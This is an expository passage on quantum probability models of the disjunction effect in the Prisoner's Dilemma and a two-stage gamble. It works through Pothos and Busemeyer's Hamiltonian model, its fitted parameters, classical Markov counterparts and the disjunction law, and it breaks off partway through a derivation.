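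A state is entangled if the product of its DD and CC amplitudes differs from the product of its DC and CD amplitudes. In the separable example above, both products are 0.2304. In (DD + CC)/√2 they are 1/2 and 0, so that state is entangled.

The state (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2) also fails the test, since the products are −1/4 and 1/4. All four pairs have probability 1/4, so the link between the player's belief and her intention appears only in the signs of the amplitudes. If she expects defection, her intention has amplitudes (1, 1)/√2, and if she expects cooperation, it has (1, −1)/√2. Both give each action probability 1/2 now, but they can lead to different choices after further deliberation.

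Classical models can also produce a match between belief and intention. If half the players in a room are in DD and half are in CC, their beliefs and intentions match as perfectly as in the state (DD + CC)/√2. Pothos and Busemeyer (2013) point out that entanglement can produce correlations too strong for any classical joint distribution, meaning a single set of probabilities for every combination of answers. Their argument involves at least three questions, however, and the Prisoner's Dilemma model has only two. Its four squared amplitudes are therefore a classical joint distribution at any given moment.

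Rossi (2020), in *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory*, calls the model "belief-action entanglement" and works out when deliberation entangles the two parts. If defecting has the same advantage whatever the opponent does, and the payoffs are the only influence, belief and intention stay separable because the payoffs rotate the intention in the same way under either belief. Defecting always earns 5 more in Pothos and Busemeyer's payoffs, so entanglement has to come from the model's coupling term, which pulls belief and intention into agreement.

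In Shafir and Tversky's game, the advantage of defecting depended on the opponent's move, so the payoffs alone could entangle belief and intention, but this would not produce a disjunction effect. Pothos and Busemeyer prove that when only the payoffs act on the state, the defection rate when the opponent's move is unknown is exactly the average of the two rates when it is known, whether or not the payoff advantages are equal. The payoffs change what the player intends under each belief but never move amplitude from one belief to the other, so the paths that begin from the two beliefs cannot interfere.

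### Why the model needs four amplitudes

In quantum theory, two questions are compatible if a person can have definite answers to both at once. They are incompatible if a definite answer to one leaves the other unsettled, and the order in which you ask them can then change the answers. Pothos and Busemeyer treat the player's belief about her opponent and her intended action as compatible, so their model has an amplitude for every pair of belief and action. It seems reasonable that someone can think "she will cooperate and I will defect" as a single thought.

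The alternative is a smaller model with only two amplitudes, which represents both belief and intention with a single arrow in a plane. "The opponent defected" and "the opponent cooperated" are perpendicular directions, and "I defect" and "I cooperate" are another perpendicular pair, rotated from the first by an angle *θ*. If a player knows that the opponent defected, her arrow points in that direction, so she defects with probability cos²*θ* and cooperates with probability sin²*θ*. If she knows that the opponent cooperated, her arrow is perpendicular to this, and the two probabilities swap.

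The chance of defecting against a known cooperator must therefore equal the chance of cooperating with a known defector. This property is called double stochasticity because, in a two-by-two table of the four probabilities, the columns as well as the rows add up to one. Shafir and Tversky's data are far from fitting it. Their students defected in 84% of games after learning that the opponent had cooperated, and cooperated in 3% after learning that the opponent had defected. Matching the 97% defection rate against known defectors requires a *θ* of about 10 degrees, which predicts 97% cooperation with known cooperators. The students cooperated in 16% of those games.

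In the smaller model, the two informed defection rates must add up to 100%. The model can describe players who copy the opponent, players who do the opposite, and players who choose at random, but not players who usually defect in both cases. The two rates add up to 181% for Shafir and Tversky's students and 149% for Li and Taplin's. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu report one data set that satisfies the condition, from an experiment by Tesař, who proposed a model with two amplitudes.

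The four-part state avoids the problem because it has two directions in which the player defects, DD and CD. The arrows for the two informed states are still perpendicular, but deliberation can turn one towards DD and the other towards CD, so the player defects in both cases. The two-part model has only one direction for defecting, and two perpendicular arrows cannot both point along it.

Rakow raised the general worry that if modellers decide whether two questions are compatible after seeing the data, quantum theory can accommodate both results that obey classical probability and results that violate it. Pothos and Busemeyer answered that modellers can usually test for incompatibility by checking whether the order of the questions matters, and that their default assumption is that questions about distinct properties are incompatible. Their model of the Prisoner's Dilemma departs from that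 default because, they say, the alternative conflicts with the observed choice rates. Those rates are good grounds for rejecting the two-part model, but since they were used to choose the four-part model, the fact that they break the 100% rule doesn't also count as a prediction of that model.

In the model, belief and intention are compatible only when they are measured at the same moment. If a player predicts the opponent's move before deliberating and chooses her own move afterwards, the state rotates in between, so making the prediction can change her choice.

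## How payoffs and wishful thinking change the state until a choice is made

In Pothos and Busemeyer's model, two terms act on a player's state simultaneously while she deliberates. The payoff term pulls her towards the move that earns her more, and the coupling term pulls her belief about the opponent into agreement with her own intention. The payoff term alone produces the same high rate of defection in all three conditions, and the coupling term alone does not change the rate of defection. The disjunction effect appears only when both terms act together.

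### The equation of motion

The state changes according to Schrödinger's equation, which in physics describes how quantum systems change over time:

i d*ψ*/d*t* = *Hψ*

Here *ψ* is the list of four amplitudes, *t* is time and i is √−1. *H* is the Hamiltonian, a matrix with one row and one column for each pair of belief and action. Multiplying *ψ* by *H* gives a new list. To get its first entry, you multiply each number in the first row of *H* by the matching amplitude and add the results. The other rows give the other entries in the same way. Multiplying the new list by −i gives the rate at which each amplitude is changing. Physicists include a constant of nature in the equation, which the psychological models usually set to 1.

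The solution is

*ψ*(*t*) = exp(−i*Ht*) *ψ*(0)

The exponential of a matrix is the usual series 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 and so on, with −i*Ht* replacing *x* and the identity matrix *I* replacing the 1. Multiplying a list by *I* leaves it unchanged. The Hamiltonian here is symmetrical about its diagonal, so the factor i keeps the length of the state at one.

The series becomes very simple when *H*² = *I*, which means that multiplying a list by *H* twice gives back the original list. The even powers then add up to a cosine and the odd powers to a sine:

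exp(−i*Ht*) = cos(*t*) *I* − i sin(*t*) *H*

At *t* = π/2 the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, which leaves only −i*H*.

### The pull of the payoffs

The payoff term consists of two separate blocks, one for each belief about the opponent. Each block acts on the amplitudes of the player's two intentions, and all its entries are divided by √(1 + *μ*²):

| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | *μ* | 1 |
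| **Cooperate** | 1 | −*μ* |

The number *μ* rises with the amount a player gains by defecting. The 1s let amplitude flow between the two intentions, and without them the probabilities would never change. The two entries with *μ* have opposite signs, which favours one intention over the other, whereas an even split would stay even if *μ* were 0. Dividing by √(1 + *μ*²) makes the square of the block equal to *I*, so the simple formula applies.

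A player who has heard that the opponent defected starts with the amplitudes (1, 1)/√2 for her two intentions. At *t* = π/2 they have become (1 + *μ*, 1 − *μ*)/√(2(1 + *μ*²)), times −i, which does not affect the probabilities. Squaring the first one gives

P(defect) = (1 + *μ*)²/(2(1 + *μ*²)) = 1/2 + *μ*/(1 + *μ*²)

At other times, sin²(*t*) multiplies the second part. The probability of defecting therefore rises from one half to its highest value at *t* = π/2, falls back to one half at *t* = π, and repeats this cycle indefinitely.

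The same formula applies to a player who has heard that the opponent cooperated, but with a separate value of *μ*. In Pothos and Busemeyer's example game, defecting earns 5 more in both cases, so the two values are equal. The gains have to be rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the range in which Pothos and Busemeyer say that the probability rises over time. Without rescaling, *μ* would be 5 and the defection rate only 69%, because the formula peaks at *μ* = 1, where the player is certain to defect, and then declines. With *μ* = 0.51, the value they eventually fitted, the payoff term alone gives a defection rate of 90%.

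With payoffs alone, the quantum model predicts the same 90% defection rate when the player does not know the opponent's move, because the two starting beliefs cannot interfere. Suppose the final amplitudes are (*a*, *b*, 0, 0) for a player told that the opponent defected and (0, 0, *c*, *d*) for one told that the opponent cooperated. The uninformed player then ends at (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*)/√2 and defects with probability (|*a*|² + |*c*|²)/2, the average of the two informed rates.

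The payoff term can also match almost any single rate, because *μ* between −1 and 1 covers every probability from 0 to 1. *A Generalized Quantum-Inspired Decision Making Model for Intelligent Agent* (Hu and Loo, 2014) applies it to a game in which a friend offers you a share of $7 and neither of you gets anything if you refuse. The paper gives each possible offer its own *μ* and compares the model with a survey of 302 people. The values rise to 0.38 for $4 and then fall to 0.04 for the whole $7, so $7 counts as less attractive than $3, which would not happen with any sensible measure of gain. Because each rate has its own adjustable number, a close match is guaranteed and does not support the model.

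### The pull towards agreement

The coupling term multiplies the following matrix by −*γ*/√2, where *γ* sets the strength of the pull:

| | DD | DC | CD | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DD** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **DC** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **CD** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **CC** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The off-diagonal 1s connect DD with CD and DC with CC. The states in each pair have the same intended move but different beliefs. The coupling term therefore moves amplitude between beliefs but never between intentions, so on its own it cannot change the probability of defecting.

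Suppose this term acts alone, with *γ* = 1, on the uninformed state (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Multiplying the state by the matrix gives (1, 0, 0, 1). The simple formula applies again and gives the state i(1, 0, 0, 1)/√2 at *t* = π/2. The common factor i does not affect any probabilities, so this is equivalent to the entangled state (DD + CC)/√2.

The same pull acts on players who already know the opponent's move. A player who has heard that the opponent defected starts from (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and ends at i(1, −1, 1, 1)/2, which gives each of the four pairs a probability of one quarter. She again thinks the opponent is equally likely to have cooperated or defected, despite what she has heard.

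Pothos and Busemeyer based this term on cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people change their beliefs to fit their actions. A player who is inclined to cooperate would come to think that the opponent will cooperate too. They note that monkeys also show dissonance effects, so they think the model might apply to other animals. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu use Shafir and Tversky's phrase "wishful thinking" for the same tendency. Rossi sets *γ* to 0 to simplify a calculation, but calls this unrealistic because people cannot suppress the tendency.

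Busemeyer and colleagues published an earlier version of the model in 2006. It used a cruder link that carried amplitude directly between DD and CC, so belief and intention changed together, which they compared to quasi-magical thinking. The model had four adjustable numbers, including the decision time and the informed players' initial intentions. When they fitted it to their own experiment, a player told that the opponent had defected began deliberation already fully intending to defect. The 2009 model improves on this by starting every player from an even split, so all the differences must come from the payoffs and the coupling.

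Both versions need a term that connects the two beliefs. Broekaert, Basieva and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum-like dynamics applied to cognition*, call it a "mixer" and show that a quantum model without one obeys the law of total probability. They also point out that modellers have used only a few of the many possible Hamiltonians, and hope to make the choice less ad hoc than it arguably is in some current models. The coupling matrix is one way to express "belief follows intention" mathematically, but the psychological idea does not require this particular matrix.

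### Working through the full model

Pothos and Busemeyer add the two terms, so that both act throughout deliberation. The matrices do not commute, so applying one and then the other gives a different result from applying them in the reverse order. If a player weighed the payoffs first and only then adjusted her beliefs, the coupling term would not change her choice, and she would defect 90% of the time in every condition.

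The exponential of the combined Hamiltonian looks like a job for a computer, but squaring *H* makes it possible to do it by hand. The square of the payoff term is *I* and the square of the coupling term is *γ*²*I*. The two cross products add up to −√2*γM*, where *M* is a new matrix, so

*H*² = (1 + *γ*²)*I* − √2*γM*

With the pairs in the usual order, the rows of *M* are (*μ*, 0, *μ*, 1), (0, *μ*, 1, −*μ*), (*μ*, 1, −*μ*, 0) and (1, −*μ*, 0, −*μ*), all divided by √(1 + *μ*²). Multiplying *M* by itself gives

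*M*² = ((1 + 2*μ*²)/(1 + *μ*²)) *I*

Let *m* be the square root of the number in front of *I*. Any state then splits into two parts, one of which *M* multiplies by *m* and the other by −*m*. On each part, *H*² acts as an ordinary number *ω*², so the series again adds up to a cosine and a sine:

exp(−i*Ht*) = cos(*ωt*) *I* − i (sin(*ωt*)/*ω*) *H*

The fitted values are *μ* = 0.51 and *γ* = 2.09. They give *m* = 1.098, and *ω*² is 5.368 − 3.246 = 2.12 for one part and 5.368 + 3.246 = 8.61 for the other. The two parts therefore turn at speeds of 1.46 and 2.94. Applying the formula to each part at *t* = π/2 and adding the results gives these probabilities:

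| Pair | Told that the opponent defected | Told that the opponent cooperated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.458 |
| DC | 0.156 | 0.303 | 0.356 |
| CD | 0.355 | 0.558 | 0.107 |
| CC | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| **Player defects (DD + CD)** | **0.81** | **0.65** | **0.57** |

Hu and Loo ran the model with the same settings and got the same figures for the informed players, except that 0.0387 is misprinted as 0.3887.

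The average of the two informed rates is 0.73, so the interference term is 0.57 − 0.73 = −0.16. The amplitudes on the two pairs in which the player defects show where it comes from:

| Pair | Told that the opponent defected | Told that the opponent cooperated | Sum divided by √2 (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | −0.350 + 0.573i | −0.241 + 0.180i | −0.417 + 0.533i |
| CD | −0.241 − 0.545i | −0.187 + 0.723i | −0.302 + 0.126i |

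On DD, the two informed amplitudes have matching signs and reinforce each other, so the probability is 0.46 for the uninformed player, compared with an average of 0.27 for the informed players. On CD, the imaginary parts have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so the uninformed player's probability is 0.11, compared with an informed average of 0.46. The loss of 0.35 on CD outweighs the gain of 0.19 on DD. In psychological terms, the uninformed player defects less because she rarely ends up expecting cooperation and planning to exploit it.

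A classical counterpart with the same two pulls, in which probabilities flow between the pairs instead of amplitudes, cannot produce this cancellation.

### How good the fit is

The model's rates of 0.81, 0.65 and 0.57 are close to the observed rates of 0.84, 0.66 and 0.55 that Pothos and Busemeyer wanted to match. For the two-stage gamble, *μ* is the advantage of playing again and *γ* is the tendency of people who intend to play again to believe that they won. With *μ* = 0.59 and *γ* = 1.74, the model gives 0.68, 0.58 and 0.37, while Tversky and Shafir observed 0.69, 0.59 and 0.36.

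In each case, the model matches three rates by adjusting two numbers, so the data are a weak test of it. *Quantum Probabilistic Models Revisited*, a review of models of this kind, compares them on three criteria, one of which is how difficult it is to find values for such parameters.

The defection rates used to fit the model to the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.84, 0.66 and 0.55, are also averages, taken over four studies. Defection was far lower in Croson's study than in the others, and without it the averages would be about 0.90, 0.78 and 0.63. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu fitted the same model to only the experiment with 88 Indiana students, and the fit was worse. The students defected in 91%, 84% and 66% of games, while the model gives 82%, 72% and 65%. The model's defection rate is still lowest when the opponent's move is unknown, but by 7 points instead of 18.

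The model would face a harder test if experimenters changed the payoffs and modellers kept *γ* fixed. The next table gives the defection rates, in percent, from the equations at *t* = π/2 for several settings.

| *μ* | *γ* | Told that the opponent defected | Told that the opponent cooperated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 49.7 | 68.4 | 43.7 |
| 0.51 | 1.5 | 61.5 | 51.4 | 30.9 |
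| 0.51 | 2.09 | 80.6 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| 0.51 | −2.09 | 64.9 | 80.6 | 88.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.09 | 81.4 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.09 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 56.7 |

Raising *μ* from 0.25 to 0.75 represents a larger gain from defecting. As expected, the model then predicts much more defection from players who know that the opponent cooperated. Oddly, it predicts less from players who know that the opponent defected, and uninformed players hardly change. At *μ* = 0.25 there is no disjunction effect, because the defection rate of uninformed players lies between the other two rates. An experiment with several payoff tables could test these predictions, but the pooled fit cannot, because it uses one value of *μ* for studies with different payoffs. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu justify using a single *μ* by saying that the gain from defecting was the same whatever the opponent did. But in the game from Shafir and Tversky's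 experiment, defecting gained 10 points against a cooperator and 5 against a defector.

Changing the sign of *γ* swaps the two informed rates and moves the unknown rate above both of them, so the model can mathematically produce the opposite of a disjunction effect just as easily. The psychological assumption that beliefs move towards agreement with intentions rules this out because it requires a positive *γ*. It doesn't determine how large *γ* should be. Pothos and Busemeyer describe the predictions as fairly robust, and interference does persist across the positive values in the table. But with *μ* at 0.51, each step in *γ* from 0 to 2.09 moves every rate by more than 10 points, and at *γ* = 1 the informed rates are in the wrong order.

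### Choosing the moment of decision

The rates in this model keep changing for as long as the player deliberates. Models with a fixed Hamiltonian inherently oscillate, as *Episodic source memory over distribution by quantum-like dynamics* (2018) notes of a similar model of memory. *More Causes Less Effect* criticizes the Prisoner's Dilemma model for the same reason, since its swing between "yes" and "no" never dies down. The modeller therefore has to specify when the player stops deliberating.

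Pothos and Busemeyer chose *t* = π/2, when the payoff term alone first reaches its peak, and suggested that this corresponds to about two seconds. *Quantum dynamical mode (QDM)* (2018), which describes a related model, also sets the time to π/2 to maximize the probability of the choice.

Taking two seconds for π/2, the fitted model gives the following defection rates, in percent, at other moments:

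| Decision time | Told that the opponent defected | Told that the opponent cooperated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 second | 34 | 76 | 52 |
| 1.5 seconds | 57 | 59 | 44 |
| 2 seconds | 81 | 65 | 57 |
| 2.5 seconds | 84 | 81 | 80 |
| 3 seconds | 84 | 81 | 79 |
| 4 seconds | 54 | 59 | 44 |

Only the row for two seconds resembles the pooled data. At 1.5 seconds the informed rates are nearly equal, and by 2.5 seconds the disjunction effect has shrunk to about one point.

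Pothos and Busemeyer defend their choice by arguing that the task is simple and that participants, who are usually paid, are motivated to answer quickly. A player should decide as soon as one move emerges as better, so the later swings would never show up in behaviour. They add that in laboratory tasks with short decision times, the probability of a choice rises steadily with time, and the payoff term reproduces this rise up to π/2.

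This defence works for the payoff term but less well for the full model. There, once a player has heard that the opponent defected, her probability of defecting falls from 50% to 34% in the first second before it climbs to 81%. If she chose as soon as one move was clearly ahead, she would often cooperate.

A reviewer also objected that people do not all decide at the same instant. Pothos and Busemeyer responded by letting decision times vary from π/4 to π, with π/2 still their own choice for the most common time, and fitted the two parameters again. The values hardly changed, to *μ* = 0.47 and *γ* = 2.10. The predicted defection rates became 0.77 when the other player is known to defect, 0.64 when the other player is known to cooperate, and 0.58 when the other player's move is unknown. The unknown rate is still below both informed rates, but it is only 6 points below the lower one, compared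 with 11 in the pooled data.

Busemeyer and colleagues proposed in 2006 that experimenters put players under time pressure, since a deadline should directly affect *t*. This would be a demanding test of the later model. If the two-second estimate is roughly right, players who had to answer within one second should cooperate with known defectors about twice as often as they defect against them.

### Beliefs that drift away from what the player was told

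In the model, information acts only once, when projection removes the pairs that do not fit it. After that, the coupling term can move amplitude back onto those pairs. A player told that the opponent defected ends deliberation with a weight of 39% (0.355 + 0.039) on "the opponent cooperated", and a player told that the opponent cooperated ends with 39% on "the opponent defected". With the values fitted to the gamble, a person told that she won $200 ends with 38% on having lost.

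This is hard to accept as psychology. Dissonance may lead people to revise a guess to suit their plans, but these players have been told what their opponent did, which bears directly on their choice. In Hristova and Grinberg's eye-tracking study, informed players looked mostly at the two payoffs that were still possible, which also suggests that they accepted what they were told. Pothos and Busemeyer describe the coupling term as a change in what the player believes the opponent will do. The model would be easier to accept if "belief" meant only the case a player is imagining, since she can imagine cooperation while knowing that it did not happen.

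The end state also fits the idea of wishful thinking badly. The uninformed player starts with even odds on the opponent's move and ends with 81% on defection. She cooperates with probability 0.43, but most of this, 0.36, comes from DC, in which she expects the opponent to defect. A wishful cooperator should be in CC, expecting the opponent to cooperate too, but CC has a probability of only 0.08. This happens because the coupling strength *γ* is so large. Acting alone for a time π/2, a coupling of strength 1 brings belief and intention into perfect agreement. A coupling of strength 2.09 goes through slightly more than a full cycle in that time, leaving them in agreement with probability 0.51, hardly more than at the start. Asking players immediately after they choose what they expect the opponent to do would show whether their beliefs end up this way.

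One fix is to switch the coupling off when the player knows the opponent's move, as in later models described by Busemeyer, Asano and Lu. In the 2009 model, the payoff term alone gives both kinds of informed player the same defection rate when the gain from defecting is the same, but the pooled rates are 84% and 66%. Matching them without the coupling would require a separate *μ* for each informed condition, and with *γ* that makes three adjustable parameters for three rates. The model's two-parameter fit therefore depends on letting informed players become less certain of the move they have just been told.

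## Whether the choices violate classical probability, and how much interference can explain

Pothos and Busemeyer also built a classical counterpart to their quantum model. It has the same four pairs of belief and intention and the same two pulls, but it uses ordinary probabilities instead of amplitudes, and these flow between the pairs while the player deliberates. They proved that this Markov model cannot produce a disjunction effect, because its defection rate in the unknown condition always lies between the two informed rates.

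### The classical counterpart

An uninformed player starts with probability 1/4 on each of DD, DC, CD and CC. If she learns that the opponent defected, she has probability 1/2 on each of DD and DC. If she learns that the opponent cooperated, she has probability 1/2 on each of CD and CC.

The payoffs move probability from "I cooperate" to "I defect" at a rate *μ*, and back at a rate of 1. With *μ* = 9, the chance of defecting rises from 50% towards 90% and stays there, whereas in the quantum model it would fall again. The coupling moves probability at a rate *γ* towards the pairs in which belief and intention agree, and at a rate of 1 away from them. With *γ* = 10, the coupling acting alone for one unit of time gives an uninformed player a probability of about 0.45 for each of DD and CC and 0.05 for each of DC and CD.

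Let *x* be the defection rate when players know that the opponent defected, *y* the rate when they know that the opponent cooperated, and *u* the rate when they don't know the opponent's choice. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the uninformed player expects defection with probability *p*. Her four probabilities are then *p* times those of a player who knows that the opponent defected, plus 1 − *p* times those of a player who knows that the opponent cooperated. With even odds, (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is half of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) plus half of (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2).
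2. The amount of probability that leaves a pair is proportional to the amount there, so the two portions flow independently of each other. However long the player deliberates, her probabilities remain the same mix of the two informed players' probabilities.
3. The chance of defecting is the sum of the probabilities of DD and CD, so *u* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*.

With Shafir and Tversky's informed rates of 97% and 84%, *u* cannot be below 84%. Their students defected in 63% of games when they did not know the opponent's move.

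The proof assumes that an informed player starts deliberating as an uninformed player would, except that she has dropped the pairs that the news rules out and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. It also assumes that probability flows at the same rates in all three conditions.

Pothos and Busemeyer relaxed the second assumption by letting the coupling act only on uninformed players. This does not help, because the coupling changes what a player expects but not what she intends. Their argument is exact when the gain from defecting is the same against either move. If the gains differ, the coupling can shift the player towards one belief and so change the weights in the average, but her defection rate still stays between the two informed rates.

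Other changes do produce the effect. One is to let the payoffs influence players less when they do not know the opponent's move, roughly as Shafir and Tversky proposed when they argued that the reasons for defecting lose their force. After long deliberation, the defection rate in the Markov model is *μ*/(1 + *μ*). Setting *μ* to 32 for players who know that the opponent defected, 5.25 for players who know that the opponent cooperated, and 1.7 for players who do not know gives rates of 97%, 84% and 63%. This fit is not evidence for the model, because it uses three parameters to match three rates, but the model is entirely classical. The proof therefore excludes only Markov models that treat the three conditions alike.

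### Telling a player the move

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens object that rates like these could not violate the law of total probability even in principle. The law relates rates only within a single probability distribution. Telling a player the opponent's move is an intervention that can change how she chooses, so the rates with the move known and with it unknown come from different distributions.

In their example of the two-stage gamble, half the people would play again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost, so nobody would play again without knowing the outcome.

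| | Knows she won | Knows she lost | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the population | plays | declines | declines |
| The other half | declines | plays | declines |
| Share who play again | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The rate of playing again is far lower when the result is unknown than after a known win or a known loss, but nobody violates the sure-thing principle, because nobody would play again in both known cases. The law of total probability also holds within each group. Among people who learn the result, the overall rate of playing again is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Among people who don't, winning or losing makes no difference to what they do, so the rate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. The equation fails only if its left side comes from the people who don't know the result and its right side from the people who do. According to Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, neither probability theory nor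 the sure-thing principle requires this mixed equation to hold.

Dzhafarov and Kon, in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, make the same point about a wide range of similar claims. They argue that classical probability is an abstract mathematical theory, like set theory, and that no experiment can contradict it because it does not predict which distributions will occur under different conditions. They also report that Busemeyer told them in 2018 that he and his colleagues use "violations of the law" to mean only that the probability of an event can depend on which other events are recorded with it. Under that definition, the two sides have little left to disagree about.

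The mathematical argument is sound, and it rebuts the claim that experiments have already refuted classical probability. But Dzhafarov and Kon apply the same reasoning to the two-slit experiment in physics, in which the number of particles that reach a detector with both slits open differs from the sum of the numbers with each slit open alone. The three counts come from different arrangements of the apparatus, so they don't violate classical probability either. Physicists still use quantum theory because it correctly predicts how many particles arrive. A quantum model of choice could be justified in the same way, if it predicted the unknown rate from the informed rates better than its rivals do.

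Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also limit their claim to experiments that reveal the outcome. It does not cover experiments in which players guess the opponent's move, because the experimenter gives those players no information.

### Players who are not certain either way

The mixed equation would hold if uninformed players behaved like a mixture of informed ones. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) traces the apparent conflict with the data to this assumption. It takes the two events in the law of total probability to be the player's expectations that the opponent will defect or cooperate. Putting the informed rates into the law then requires assuming that expecting a move has the same effect as knowing it, and that every uninformed player is certain which move the opponent will make. The second assumption leaves out anyone who thinks the opponent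 will probably defect but isn't sure.

Their own model gives each player a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they expect the opponent to defect, and sorts players into groups by that number. Three groups are enough. Players near 1 defect as often as those who know the opponent defected, and players near 0 defect as often as those who know the opponent cooperated. No experiment of this kind has measured how often the players in between defect, so the modeller can choose that rate freely.

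For Shafir and Tversky's data, suppose 10% of players are sure their opponent will defect, 10% are sure their opponent will cooperate and 80% are unsure. The two sure groups contribute 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.181 to the overall defection rate. To reach the observed 0.63, the unsure players must contribute 0.449, so they defect 56% of the time. Nasu and Maruyama prove that this method can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, provided the sure groups are small enough. Their model can therefore match every such set of three rates that a quantum model can produce.

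The model can fit any three rates, so it doesn't predict them, and the 56% comes from the same rate it is meant to explain. The model also doesn't explain why unsure players would defect less than players who are sure of either move. In Pothos and Busemeyer's game, defecting earns 5 more whatever the opponent does, so a player who only wants to earn more should defect however likely they think the opponent is to defect. Nasu and Maruyama claim only that the three rates do not require quantum probability, and their proof establishes that, but choosing between the models requires other evidence.

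Their model has one testable consequence. If players defect less often when the opponent's move is unknown than when they know either move, the unsure players in the unknown condition must defect even less often than the average for that condition, because the sure players raise it. An experimenter could ask players to state their expectation as a percentage and see whether defection dips in the middle of the scale, although asking may itself change what players do.

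In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove more generally that essentially any data from people making several decisions in a row has a classical Markov model, provided that making one decision can change the state of mind that produces the next. Effects such as interference rule out only classical models in which a decision reveals the person's state of mind without changing it. To exclude classical models altogether, researchers would need to have people make two decisions in parallel and find correlations between the answers that are too strong for any classical model, known as a violation of a Bell inequality. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments do not provide such data.

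### The disjunction law

Group rates can still prove that some people broke the sure-thing principle. Each of Shafir and Tversky's triads was one student's three choices on one payoff table. Out of every 100 triads, the student cooperated with a known defector in 3 and with a known cooperator in 16, so the student defected in both informed conditions in at least 81. Under the principle, the student would also have defected in those triads when the opponent's choice was unknown. Students defected in the unknown condition in only 63 of every 100 triads, so at least 18 broke the principle. Shafir and Tversky's direct count was about 25 per 100.

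Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the general rule the disjunction law. If everyone obeys the sure-thing principle, then

*x* + *y* − 1 ≤ *u* ≤ *x* + *y*

Applying the same argument to cooperation gives the upper limit. This limit does not constrain the results in most of these experiments, because the two informed defection rates add up to more than 100%. The next table compares the lower limit with the observed rates, in percent.

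| Experiment | Lowest unknown rate allowed | Observed unknown rate | Obeys the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 81 | 63 | no, by 18 |
| Li and Taplin | 49 | 60 | yes |
| Busemeyer and colleagues, Indiana students | 75 | 66 | no, by 9 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 77 | 73 | no, by 4 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs | 78 | 80 | yes |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 81 | 79 | no, by 2 |
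| Hristova and Grinberg, round payoffs, moves fixed in advance | 74 | 86 | yes |
| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* | 50 | 64.1 | yes |
| Two-stage gamble, Tversky and Shafir | 28 | 36 | yes |

The first and third experiments violate the law of total probability by a wide margin. Each had about 500 games per condition, so the standard error of the shortfall is roughly 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because each student played many games. Hristova and Grinberg's shortfalls of 4 and 2 points could easily be due to chance, since only 33 and 27 people took part.

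The pooled rates that Pothos and Busemeyer fitted (84%, 66% and 55%) obey the law, which allows an unknown rate as low as 50%, but only because the pool includes Croson's study. Without it, the average unknown rate is about 63%, below the minimum of 68%.

Group choice rates can satisfy the law of total probability even when individuals violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose half the people defect in both informed conditions and cooperate in the unknown condition, while the other half do the reverse. The defection rate is then 50% in all three conditions, which is within the law's limits, but every person violates the principle.

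The gamble is a real case of this kind. Its group rates obey the law, and a population with no violations at all could have produced them:

- 28% of people play again in every condition.
- 41% play again only after a known win, except that about a fifth of them (8% of the population) also play when they don't know the result.
- 31% play again only after a known loss.

This gives 69%, 59% and 36%, exactly the rates Tversky and Shafir observed. But they had asked the same 98 people all three questions, and 30 broke the principle: 26 would play after either known result but not without knowing, and 4 did the opposite. When different people answer each version, this count is impossible. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens prove that the disjunction law is then the strictest test, because some population that obeys the principle can produce any three rates within the law's limits.

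Nasu and Maruyama's model preserves classical probability but not the sure-thing principle, which Shafir and Tversky's experiment was designed to test. If the model describes the same players in all three conditions and matches the experiment's rates, at least 18% of those players break the principle.

### A ceiling on interference

The quantum model also cannot violate the disjunction law if the informed states are projections of the uninformed state, the state changes in the same way in every condition, and players choose by the same measurement in every condition. Pothos and Busemeyer's model meets all three requirements.

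The derivation is easiest in terms of cooperation rates, so let *r* = 1 − *x* be the rate when the opponent is known to defect and *s* = 1 − *y* the rate when the opponent is known to cooperate.

1. Let *α* be the starting state of a player who knows that the opponent defected, and *β* that of a player who knows that the opponent cooperated. Because these are projections, the uninformed state is √*p* *α* + √(1 − *p*) *β*, where *p* is the uninformed player's probability for "the opponent defected".
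2. Deliberation rotates the whole state. Afterwards, keep only the amplitudes on the pairs in which the player cooperates, and call these lists *a* for the player who started from *α* and *b* for the player who started from *β*. Their squared lengths are *r* and *s*.
3. Rotating a sum gives the same result as rotating each part and then adding. The uninformed player's cooperating amplitudes are therefore √*p* *a* + √(1 − *p*) *b*, and the squared length of this list is her rate of cooperation, 1 − *u*.
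4. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so 1 − *u* ≤ (√*p* √*r* + √(1 − *p*) √*s*)².
5. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if you multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products, the square of the total is at most the product of the lists' sums of squares. For the lists (√*p*, √(1 − *p*)) and (√*r*, √*s*), those sums are 1 and *r* + *s*. So 1 − *u* ≤ *r* + *s*.

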